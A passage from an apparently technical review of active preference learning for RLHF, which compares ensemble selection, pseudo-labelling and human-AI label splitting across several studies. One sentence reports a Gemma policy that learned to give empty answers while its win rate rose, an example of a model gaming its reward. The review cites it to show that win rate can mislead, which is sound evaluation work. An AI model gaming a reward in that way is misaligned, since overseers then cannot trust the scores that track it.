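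The paper reports very large gains from both online training and the ensemble, but it shows the separate gains only as curves and gives a number only for the two combined. A team that already trains online therefore shouldn't expect to save nine labels in ten by adding an ensemble.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that sets how much training reinforces each answer. They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, but those versions performed worse.

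The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each choice at random from its predicted probabilities, so the labels were noisy. The same model then judged the finished policies. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method learns the preferences of this simulated labeller. Asghari and colleagues argue that the result is more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger, and so more complex, than the policy. But the simulator's noise follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes. People can also misread, get tired or apply different standards, which the experiment did not simulate.

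### The thousandfold projection

The paper also projects that the full method would match a billion offline labels with one million, a thousandfold saving. Nobody has run either experiment. The figure comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method, and b determines how fast the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the full method and b₂ to offline RLHF. b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂ for the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million.

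The thousandfold saving, unlike the measured tenfold one, is a guess that assumes the two curves keep their shape. Small errors in the fit can greatly change a projection this far beyond the data. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100%, although a 9-billion-parameter model may reach its limits first.

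### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a wider choice of answers, with 30 open-weight models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answering every prompt. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model predicts a range of plausible rewards for each answer, and a rule picks one pair of answers per prompt for labelling.

The paper introduces two rules, both of which look for a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible gap, measured from the top of one answer's range to the bottom of the other's. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a random reward from each answer's range and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. Suppose four answers have these ranges:

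| Answer | Lowest plausible reward | Highest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 3.5 |

DeltaUCB picks A and C, with a possible gap of 7. Double reverse Thompson sampling usually pairs A or D with B or C. Ordinary double Thompson sampling usually picks A and D, the two that look best. Infomax picks B and C, whose order is the least certain.

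The team used each rule to build a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons, labelled by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy by DPO on each dataset, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for the policy and by RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Rule | Policy | Reward model |
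|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 chosen at random. That is the basis for the paper's claim of equal or better results with one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to perform as well as those trained on the full dataset.

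The method in the last row of the table produced the best policy without using any labels or uncertainty estimates. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's answer is better. DPO on these prompts evidently benefits from a clear contrast between good and bad answers, and there are cheaper ways to get that contrast than asking people.

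The new rules also choose pairs whose labels are easy to predict. On a scale from 1 to 5, the labeller gave an average of 4.75 to the preferred answers chosen by double reverse Thompson sampling and 1.97 to the rejected ones. For random pairs, the averages were 4.52 and 3.56. A person labelling the pairs chosen by double reverse Thompson sampling would mostly confirm what the reward model already predicted. This is nearly the opposite of the original idea, which was to use human labels where the model is likely to be wrong. The case for active selection is stronger for reward models, where the fixed Qwen pairs did far worse than random choice.

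The advantage also depends on the method used to train the policy. Double reverse Thompson sampling beat random choice by 0.081 with DPO, but by only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO difference is no larger than the standard deviation between repeated training runs. Random choice still needed a large dataset to get that close, so the new rules saved labels.

Another test varied which models supplied the answers. Double reverse Thompson sampling improved the policy by 0.112 with all 30 models, by 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and by 0.017 with only the 15 largest. So the rule needs some weak answers to choose from.

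Other details make the headline figures look slightly better than they should. The team tuned the settings of the active rules on the same benchmarks it used to report results, while random choice had no settings to tune. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average improvements were 0.114 and 0.101, a little below the figures in the table but still more than twice the figure for random choice. The frozen reward model was also a Skywork model, and the one-sixth figure doesn't count the preference pairs that model had already been trained on.

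### Random choice as a strong baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested Active Preference Learning, Muldrew and colleagues' method, which picks high-entropy prompts and then answer pairs with large implicit-reward margins. Lee and colleagues trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO, so the random baseline also learned from fresh answers. The prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers were DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model; the stronger Skywork; the safety-focused Beaver; and three versions of GPT-5.

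Active Preference Learning had a higher average win rate than random choice in 10 of the 27 published combinations of task, labeller and policy, and a lower one in the other 17. Random choice had the higher average in all six combinations that used GPT-5 as the labeller.

| Prompts | Labeller | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.855 | 0.785 |
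| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 3, 1.7B | 0.851 | 0.664 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma, 2B | 0.685 | 0.651 |
| General | GPT-5-nano | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.534 | 0.491 |
| General | GPT-5-mini | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.581 | 0.516 |
| General | GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.547 | 0.490 |

These comparisons are against the policy before preference training, so a win rate of 0.49 means that training on the labels did not improve it. Oh and colleagues fairly describe the overall result as no consistent advantage for active selection, but in their results active selection did worse for the strongest labellers.

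Win rate can be a poor measure of progress. In one run, Gemma trained with Beaver as the labeller gradually stopped answering. After 500 steps, all 16 of its sampled responses were empty, yet its win rate had risen above 0.70. The team therefore also measured accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to check whether each policy had kept its general abilities.

Active selection had its clearest success with Gemma on harmlessness prompts. With random selection, Gemma's accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 percentage points when Beaver was the labeller and 12.35 points when DeBERTa was. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed with either labeller. Oh and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce the risk of collapse in fragile models.

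The evidence for this is weak, because each average covers only three runs. One collapsed run and two normal ones would produce an average loss of 9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90. The pattern also doesn't hold in other settings. On the general prompts with Skywork as the labeller, Gemma lost more than nine points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa on the same prompts, Llama lost 9.42 points with active selection and gained 1.11 with random choice.

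Active selection also took 20.2 times as long as random choice, with each cycle of querying and updating taking 181 seconds instead of 9. That is a serious delay when a model supplies the labels almost instantly. It matters less when people do the labeling, because one person working at the pace of the Skywork annotators would need between 11 minutes and more than five hours to label 64 comparisons. Much of the extra time may also come from the entropy step, which Muldrew and colleagues recommended leaving out, but Oh and colleagues didn't time the method without it.

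### Why the results disagree

The four language model studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Source of the estimate | Pairs it favours | Source of the answers | Main baseline | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ensemble of 10 | Answers that might be best | One fixed policy | Random pairs | Gemini Pro reward model |
| Asghari and colleagues | Ensemble of 100 | Highest variance | One policy, updated online | Offline RLHF | Gemini 1.5 Pro reward model |
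| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Ensemble of 20 on a trained reward model | Largest possible gap in quality | 30 models | Random pairs and fixed heuristics | Qwen 3 235B |
| Oh and colleagues | The policy's own probabilities | High entropy, then large margin | One policy, updated online | Random pairs, online | Reward models and GPT-5 |

The choice of baseline explains part of the gap between the tenfold saving and the null result. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues used a random baseline that was already online, more like the intermediate online version in the Google DeepMind study, which did well without uncertainty estimates. Asghari and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of the offline and online versions directly supports this explanation. But their full method also beat the online version, so the baseline can't explain the whole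 disagreement.

The studies also measured different things. Asghari and colleagues measured how many labels each method needs to reach a given win rate, while Oh and colleagues gave every method the same budget and published the results at the end of training. Those results could miss an early saving, because two methods can end up equal even if one got there much sooner, as happened with SimPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. But a difference in speed wouldn't explain why active selection ended up worse than random choice with every version of GPT-5.

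The acquisition rule clearly affects how much the policy improves. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the improvement ranged from 0.016 to 0.127 depending on the rule, with the same answers, estimator and labeller. Infomax, which follows the same principle as the rule of Asghari and colleagues, did worse than random choice. One difference is that DPO trains the policy directly on the selected pairs, while Asghari and colleagues use the pairs to train a reward model, which then scores other answers for the policy to learn from. When *ActiveUltraFeedback* used the infomax pairs to train a reward model, they did about as well as random ones. Uncertain pairs may be useful for training a reward model and clear contrasts for DPO, but no experiment has swapped the rules between the two systems.

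A preference for large margins can't be the deciding factor by itself, because Active Preference Learning has it too. In that method, however, both answers come from the same policy and are probably similar in quality. The large-models-only test in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also suggests that differences in quality matter, since most of the benefit disappeared when the weak models were removed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also takes its margins from a separate reward model that had already been trained extensively, while Active Preference Learning uses the policy's implicit reward, which can be confidently wrong about a change of wording.

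Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments support using an ensemble, because double Thompson sampling beat the best rule based on a single reward model. But they didn't test implicit rewards, and Oh and colleagues didn't test an ensemble. Oh and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that their null result counts against only one method. The result leaves open whether an ensemble would have helped the same policies.

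Oh and colleagues suggest instead that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that almost any sample of their answers is informative enough. They didn't test this by varying the amount of pretraining. Model size alone doesn't explain the results, since the largest saving came with a 9-billion-parameter policy, which is bigger than any of theirs. None of the four studies trained a policy with 70 billion parameters or more, and the method could save more or fewer labels at that scale.

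All four studies used simulated labellers. Oh and colleagues show that the choice of labeller can change whether active or random selection does better. On harmlessness prompts, active selection gave Llama a higher win rate when Beaver or DeBERTa was the labeller, but random selection did better with Skywork or GPT-5-mini. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the labelling method agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons from a common chat benchmark, so a selection rule that works well with this labeller might work less well with people.

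The earlier experiments with recorded human labels on Reddit summaries found smaller savings, but they couldn't use fresh answers or online training. The missing experiment would have one group of people label pairs chosen by an online ensemble and another label random pairs from an equally up-to-date policy, then count how many labels each method needs to reach the same quality.

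## Combining human labels with the model's own

Selecting comparisons for people to judge leaves many more unjudged. In the experiments of Muldrew and colleagues, 15 of every 16 candidate pairs got no label and were not used in training. Discarding these pairs is the safest design, because every label in the training data then comes from the labeller, but it wastes the computation the policy used to generate them.

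A developer can instead let the model label the pairs it predicts with high confidence, which costs almost nothing, or send some pairs to a stronger model that is cheaper than a human labeler. Both methods will add some wrong labels to the training data, and the harm depends on how many there are and whether the errors follow a pattern.

### Trusting the model above a margin

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, let the model label its confident pairs. Their method, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO), has the policy calculate the margin between the implicit rewards of two answers. If the margin is below a threshold, the algorithm asks for a human label. If it is above, the policy's own preference becomes a pseudo-label, and DPO trains on it as if a person had given it. The main experiment used a threshold of 1.5, which corresponds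 to a predicted probability of 0.82. (The paper's formula prints the two cases the wrong way round, but its text and its query counts fit this description.)

The rule comes from APPO, a more theoretical algorithm for which Ji and colleagues prove a limit on the number of queries. They assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features, and that the best answer to a prompt earns a reward at least Δ higher than any worse answer. Under these assumptions, the number of queries is at most proportional to d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how many prompts the algorithm processes. Halving Δ therefore quadruples the limit.

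The paper acknowledges that the limit doesn't apply to ADPO. It applies to APPO, which asks humans about pairs whose features earlier labels have covered poorly, and which discards the other pairs, leaving the policy unchanged. ADPO instead uses the margin to decide which pairs to ask about, and it trains on pseudo-labels for the rest.

The experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used a dataset of 62,000 comparisons. The dataset appears to be UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4, although the paper calls the labels human.

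| Training | Labels used | Average of six benchmarks | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO, threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.12 | 48.41 | 20.39 |
| Threshold 1.0, confident pairs discarded | 40,000 | 58.44 | 41.62 | 28.73 |

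ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and scored 0.35 points higher. But ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the saving in labels didn't require choosing which examples to label. ADPO's lead also depends on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged 61.70 and DPO 62.01. With the lower threshold, which produced more pseudo-labels, the model became much worse at the school maths problems in GSM8K than it was before training.

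Pseudo-labels also reduced the number of queries. With a threshold of 1.0, the algorithm asked for 16,000 labels when it trained on pseudo-labels and 40,000 when it discarded the confident pairs. A likely reason is that each pseudo-label widens the margin in the direction the policy already favoured, so more of the later pairs cross the threshold. The policy then asks less because it has become more confident, although it has learned nothing new about what people prefer. (In some cases, training on a model's own labels ends in collapse.)

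### Checking answers that agree

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, try to catch confident mistakes before they become pseudo-labels. Their method, CoAct, works on questions with a short final answer. It repeats these steps for four rounds:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question in a batch.
2. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred half of a pair, and one with the rarest becomes the rejected half.
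3. If too few solutions share the preferred answer, the pair counts as low-agreement. The threshold is four in eight for maths and five in eight for physics. The 150 pairs with the lowest agreement go to the labeller.
4. Among the high-agreement pairs, the algorithm picks the 150 whose questions lie farthest, in the model's internal representation, from questions with verified answers. These also go to the labeller.
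5. The other high-agreement pairs keep the model's label, and the other low-agreement pairs drop out.
6. The model writes new questions in the style of verified ones and labels them by the same agreement rule.
7. DPO trains the model on all the labels, with an extra term that makes the preferred solutions more probable.

Step 4 is needed because a model can make the same mistake in all eight solutions. It assumes that such mistakes happen on questions unlike the ones the model is known to have solved. In the last round with Llama 3, the labeller rejected 83% to 87% of the pairs picked by distance, so the check finds errors well. Picking the lowest-agreement pairs from the same high-agreement group found errors 70% to 74% of the time, which suggests that many pairs just above the threshold enter training with the wrong label.

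The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, with 300 labels per round. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly with each method after four rounds.

| Model and task | Before training | Random choice | Best active baseline | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school maths | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama, competition maths | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
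| Llama, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, school maths | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen, competition maths | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Qwen, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct ranked first in all six settings. The paper's text gives CoAct's lead over the strongest baseline as 4 to 8 points, but in the paper's results the lead ranges from 0.3 to 4.8 points and exceeds two points only twice. The physics test has 156 questions, so each lead there is about two questions.

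On competition maths with Llama, CoAct scored 8.5% in the first round, below every baseline (11.0% to 11.4%), and did not lead until the third. Xu, Parmar and colleagues attribute this to noisy answers from a weak starting model. Llama initially solved fewer than 5% of problems, so when its solutions agreed, they often agreed on a wrong answer.

GPT-5 supplied the labels in place of human labellers. It was given the correct answers, though a version without them gave similar results. The experiment therefore shows how CoAct works with a labeller that rarely makes mistakes, on questions that have a right answer.

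CoAct's lead comes from its extra data, the pseudo-labels and new questions, rather than from a better choice of queries. Llama trained only on the labels GPT-5 supplied scored 36.4%, 12.0% and 13.5% on the three tasks, below the best active baseline on each.

### What a noisy label is worth

CoAct includes a formula for how much the model's labels should help. If a fraction ε of them are wrong at random, a comparison on which everybody prefers answer A is labeled A with probability 1 − ε, and one on which everybody prefers B is labeled A with probability ε. The difference between these probabilities is 1 − 2ε, compared with 1 for clean labels. The information in a label scales with the square of this difference, so when 10% of the model's labels are wrong, each carries 0.8², or 0.64, times as much information as a clean one.

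The error in what a model learns shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. With N clean labels and M model labels, the improvement over the clean labels alone is

improvement = √(1 + M(1 − 2ε)² / N)

Here are the results for 1,000 clean labels and 9,000 model labels.

| Wrong model labels | Worth of one model label | Worth of the whole set, in clean labels | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
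| 10% | 0.64 | 6,760 | 2.60 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 4,240 | 2.06 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 2,440 | 1.56 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 1,360 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

At 40% noise, the 9,000 model labels add only as much as 360 clean ones.

The paper claims a guaranteed minimum improvement that its proof doesn't establish. The proof derives an upper limit on how far each policy falls short of the best one, then divides one limit by the other. A policy with a lower limit doesn't necessarily perform better.

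A noisy label carries at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information in a clean one, and it reaches that limit when people are evenly split on a pair. If 99% of people prefer one answer, a label with 10% noise carries only about 7% of the information in a clean one, because real dissent is rare and hard to tell apart from labeling errors. Confident pseudo-labels mostly go to pairs like that, so 2.6 is closer to a best case.

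The measured noise allows a rough check of the formula. GPT-5 agreed with the preferences in CoAct's datasets between 78% and 94% of the time. The 78% comes from Llama's first round on competition maths, which had 300 labels from GPT-5 and 569 from the model. The formula predicts an improvement of 1.26 for that round, but it was the round where CoAct trailed every baseline.

### When the errors have a pattern

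The formula assumes symmetric noise, meaning that every label is equally likely to be wrong whatever the pair contains. Such errors cancel out in a large dataset because most labels on any type of comparison are still correct. A model's errors tend to cluster in particular types of comparison, so they are less likely to cancel out.

Suppose a judge model always prefers the longer answer, and this is wrong on one type of pair that makes up a tenth of the data. Of its 9,000 labels, 900 are wrong, so the noise is 10% and the formula gives a predicted improvement of 2.6. But all 900 are on that type of pair, for which the 1,000 human labels include only about 100 correct ones. A reward model trained on both sets of labels will learn to prefer the wrong answer on those pairs with a probability of about 0.9. The human labels alone would have taught it to prefer the right answer, and adding more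 model labels would make the error worse.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) measured errors like these in a different task, detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Agreement between people and the two main language models ranged from 37% to 96% depending on the topic. On comments about border control, every version of the language models tested flagged more than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points.

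Some of the pattern came from how the question was asked. When the team used a single prompt to ask for an overall verdict, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about welfare and economic competition at a rate 29 percentage points higher than people did. When the team asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, that gap fell to less than one point, but the gap on border control didn't close.

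For three of the four small models trained, about 25,000 language model labels costing $28 produced better classifiers than 3,800 human labels costing $316. But classifiers trained on language model labels were more often confident when they were wrong, which makes their uncertainty less useful for finding their mistakes. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen 3.5.

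### Correcting for the model's errors with known probabilities

A statistical method can remove systematic errors from an estimate even when no one knows the pattern of those errors in advance. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, which estimates a statistic, such as an average, rather than training a language model. Two AI models each provide a free guess for every item. Researchers then spend the budget on true labels from people or on cheaper human judgements of which guess is closer to the truth.

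An algorithm first uses a small labelled sample to calculate each item's probability of receiving each kind of label, so that the final estimate is as precise as the budget allows. It then selects items at random with those probabilities. Informative items are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance of getting a true label. Because these probabilities are known, the algorithm can weight each labelled item by 1/probability to correct for the uneven selection.

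In a simplified example using comparisons, a person's choice is the true label and a judge model's choice is the guess. A developer wants to know in how many of 1,000 pairs people prefer a new policy's answer. The judge model chooses the new policy's answer in 600, but it is wrong on 85 pairs, each time in favour of the new policy. People label half of the uncertain pairs and a tenth of the confident ones, and the table shows what they would find on average.

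| Pairs | Number | Query probability | Human labels | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Confident | 900 | 0.1 | 90 | 4.5 | 10 | 45 |

Without the weights, 24.5 errors in 140 labels would put the judge's error rate at 17.5%, about twice the true rate. With the weights, the estimate is 85 errors, and the corrected count is 515 pairs. The correction removed the judge's errors even though they all went in one direction.

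This weighting doesn't work for items that had no chance of a human label. ADPO never asks humans about pairs above its confidence threshold, so no weighting can correct their pseudo-labels. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because an item with a 1% chance of a human label counts as 100 items and can swing the result. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the chance of a true label approaches zero, unless the cheaper judgements already contain all the information in the true labels. Some true labels are therefore necessary. The cheaper judgements are worth buying when they provide enough information for their price.

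The team tested the method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests. People had already rated the requests for politeness, and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied guesses. The method gave narrower 90% confidence intervals than baselines that chose at random which requests got true labels, and the intervals still contained the right value about 90% of the time. The team derived the cheaper judgements from the existing ratings rather than collecting new ones. Developers could give the same weights to human-labelled comparisons when they train a reward model, but the paper doesn't test this.

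### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger model

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model to compare a pair of responses when its uncertainty is low, and otherwise sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 6,766 human comparisons. Its uncertainty estimate measures how far a pair lies from those comparisons, much like the Bayesian linear head described earlier. The estimate leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which a stronger judge couldn't remove.

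The team compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
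| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, asking the judge about 42.5% of the pairs gave most of the benefit of asking it about all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the rule still did better than random choice for the same running time. In nine minutes, the rule reached 90.6%, while random choice reached 89.1% with nearly twice as many calls.

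The gains were smaller when the team used the combined verdicts to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided about as many randomly chosen pairs. On another chat benchmark, the best policy trained with random selection of pairs for the judge tied with the best one trained with selection by uncertainty.

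The judge's verdicts went directly into policy training and didn't update the reward model, so it will be just as uncertain about similar pairs in future. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the verdicts and sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Some systems already use human review as the last stage. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes one that labels items for an e-commerce company according to written rules. The system estimates whether a language model's immediate answer is good enough, whether reasoning first would help, or whether both are unreliable. If both are unreliable, a person reviews the item. The evaluation treats the human review as correct, though the paper notes that people can be inconsistent on subjective rules.

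Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to preference data in *RLTHF*. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. Since every pair now has a label, the team can calculate the reward model's loss on each one instead of estimating it. A high loss means the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o's choice, often because that choice conflicts with the choices GPT-4o made on similar pairs.

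The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label. It keeps the labels at the top and reverses those at the bottom, where the reward model scores the other answer much higher, without human review. People label pairs ranked just above the reversed ones. The next reward model trains on the best-supported GPT-4o labels and the human labels, which are repeated several times to give them more weight. Many of the doubtful labels in the middle are left out. After a few rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

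The human labels came from two existing datasets, and the method used 6% of the labels in Anthropic's comparisons and 7% of those in the Reddit summaries. The team then trained policies on the resulting data with DPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Source of the labels | Anthropic's comparisons | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
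| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than training on the full set of human labels, which the paper attributes to filtering out noisy labels. But the datasets may have been cleaner than usual, because the reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons. The 63% agreement between annotators cited earlier for the helpfulness part of that data would limit any model to about 76%.

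How the method mixed the two kinds of label mattered as much as the human labels themselves. On Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy started at 75.0%. After five rounds, it was 75.7% without human labels, 75.8% with human labels but without repetition and filtering, and 87.7% with all three. A small number of human corrections had almost no effect while GPT-4o's more numerous mistakes remained in the data.

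RLTHF finds labels that don't fit the rest, so it can miss a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. The reward model would learn the mistake too, so the affected pairs would have a low loss and keep their labels. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the best-supported pairs. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. These checks would show whether GPT-4o had misunderstood the task, but they could easily miss an error confined to one kind of question.

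## Training the estimator on human labels

The estimates described so far come from policies trained to write answers and reward models trained to score them, neither of which is trained to predict its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue that such estimates aren't enough. They found that prompting alone gives poor calibration, and that fine-tuning a model on a small set of its own graded answers gives much better estimates. On this view, built-in estimates need a second round of fine-tuning, which trains the estimator on human-labelled examples of the model being right and wrong.

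Training the estimator on human labels could help when the reward model is overconfident. Its loss estimates are then too low, and you can't tell from its output alone. A few hundred labels on similar comparisons would reveal the error, and an estimator trained on them could learn to predict the higher loss. But some of that loss may come from disagreement between people, so even a perfect loss estimate can lead to choosing comparisons whose labels are mostly noise.

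### A module that predicts the loss

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, built an estimator of this kind for image recognition. They attached a small network, the loss prediction module, to the main one and ran this cycle:

1. People label 1,000 images drawn at random.
2. The main network trains on the labels, and the module trains alongside it to predict the main network's loss on each image.
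3. The module scores unlabelled images, and people label the 1,000 with the highest predicted losses.
4. Both networks train on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The module takes the main network's internal features at several depths, compresses each set to 128 numbers, joins them and outputs a single number. It is much smaller than the main network, and making it deeper or wider barely changed the results.

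The obvious way to train the module is to penalise the squared difference between predicted and actual loss. Yoo and Kweon tried this, and the resulting selection was worse than earlier methods. Losses shrink as the main network improves, so the module spent its effort following the overall level instead of learning which images were harder than others. They therefore trained it on pairs of images, with the penalty

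pair penalty = max(0, 1 − (prediction for the harder image − prediction for the easier image))

where the harder image is the one with the higher actual loss. Suppose the actual losses are 2.3 and 0.1. If the module predicts 1.9 and 0.2, the order is right by more than 1 and the penalty is zero. If it predicts 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty is 1.5. Halving both actual losses would change neither figure. The output is therefore a ranking and can't be read as a loss. That is sufficient for picking the top 1,000 images, but it wouldn't support a rule with a fixed threshold, such as ADPO's.

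The table gives the results at the end of labelling. Core-set selection, one of the baselines, picks images that cover the pool as evenly as possible. The last column shows how often the module put two test images in the right order.

| Task and measure | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Learned loss | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 87.64 | 90.59 | 90.10 | 91.01 | 91% |
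| Object detection, mean average precision | 71.17 | 72.22 | 71.71 | 73.38 | about 70% |
| Human pose, body points located | 78.62 | 78.99 | 79.85 | 80.46 | about 75% |

The trained module was best on every task, but on classification it beat plain entropy by only 0.42 points. Entropy is the expected value of the loss that classifiers train on, so it already estimated that loss well. Pose estimation uses a different loss, and the module's predictions correlated with the actual losses at 0.68, compared with 0.45 for entropy. Reward models train on the same kind of loss as classifiers, which suggests that RLHF would gain less from a learned loss estimator than the pose results imply.

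Two features of the design would need attention when the labels are human preferences. The module learns from the main network's loss on its own training images, which falls as the network memorises them. A developer could avoid this problem by recording the reward model's loss on each new label before training on it. The module also doesn't account for variety, which Yoo and Kweon name as a limitation. To keep near-copies out of the classification batches, they scored only a random 10,000 images in each cycle.

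### Predicting which pseudo-labels to correct

Developers can also use a learned estimator to decide which of a model's own labels to trust. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a policy is rewarded when its final answer matches a verified one. When verified answers are expensive, developers can sample several responses to each question and treat the most common answer as correct.

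To show how this fails, the team first trained policies on maths problems in three ways, using verified answers, majority-vote answers, and majority-vote answers with the wrong ones masked out. The policy trained on all the majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Its pseudo-labels had been getting less accurate before the sharp drop, because each wrong vote made the same mistake more common in the next round. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable, which shows that they were the main cause of the collapse. The same thing happened with a model from another family and on logic puzzles. A developer can't use masking as a fix, though, because it requires knowing the correct answers.

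The next question was which wrong votes are most worth correcting. The training algorithm samples eight responses to a question, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages each response. Wang and colleagues define the corrective advantage gap as the distance between the eight advantages A under the verified answer and the eight advantages Ã under the pseudo-label:

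gap = √ Σ (A − Ã)²

If the majority is right, the gap is zero. If five of the eight responses agree on a wrong answer, the gap depends on how many of the other three are right.

| Correct responses among the other three | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

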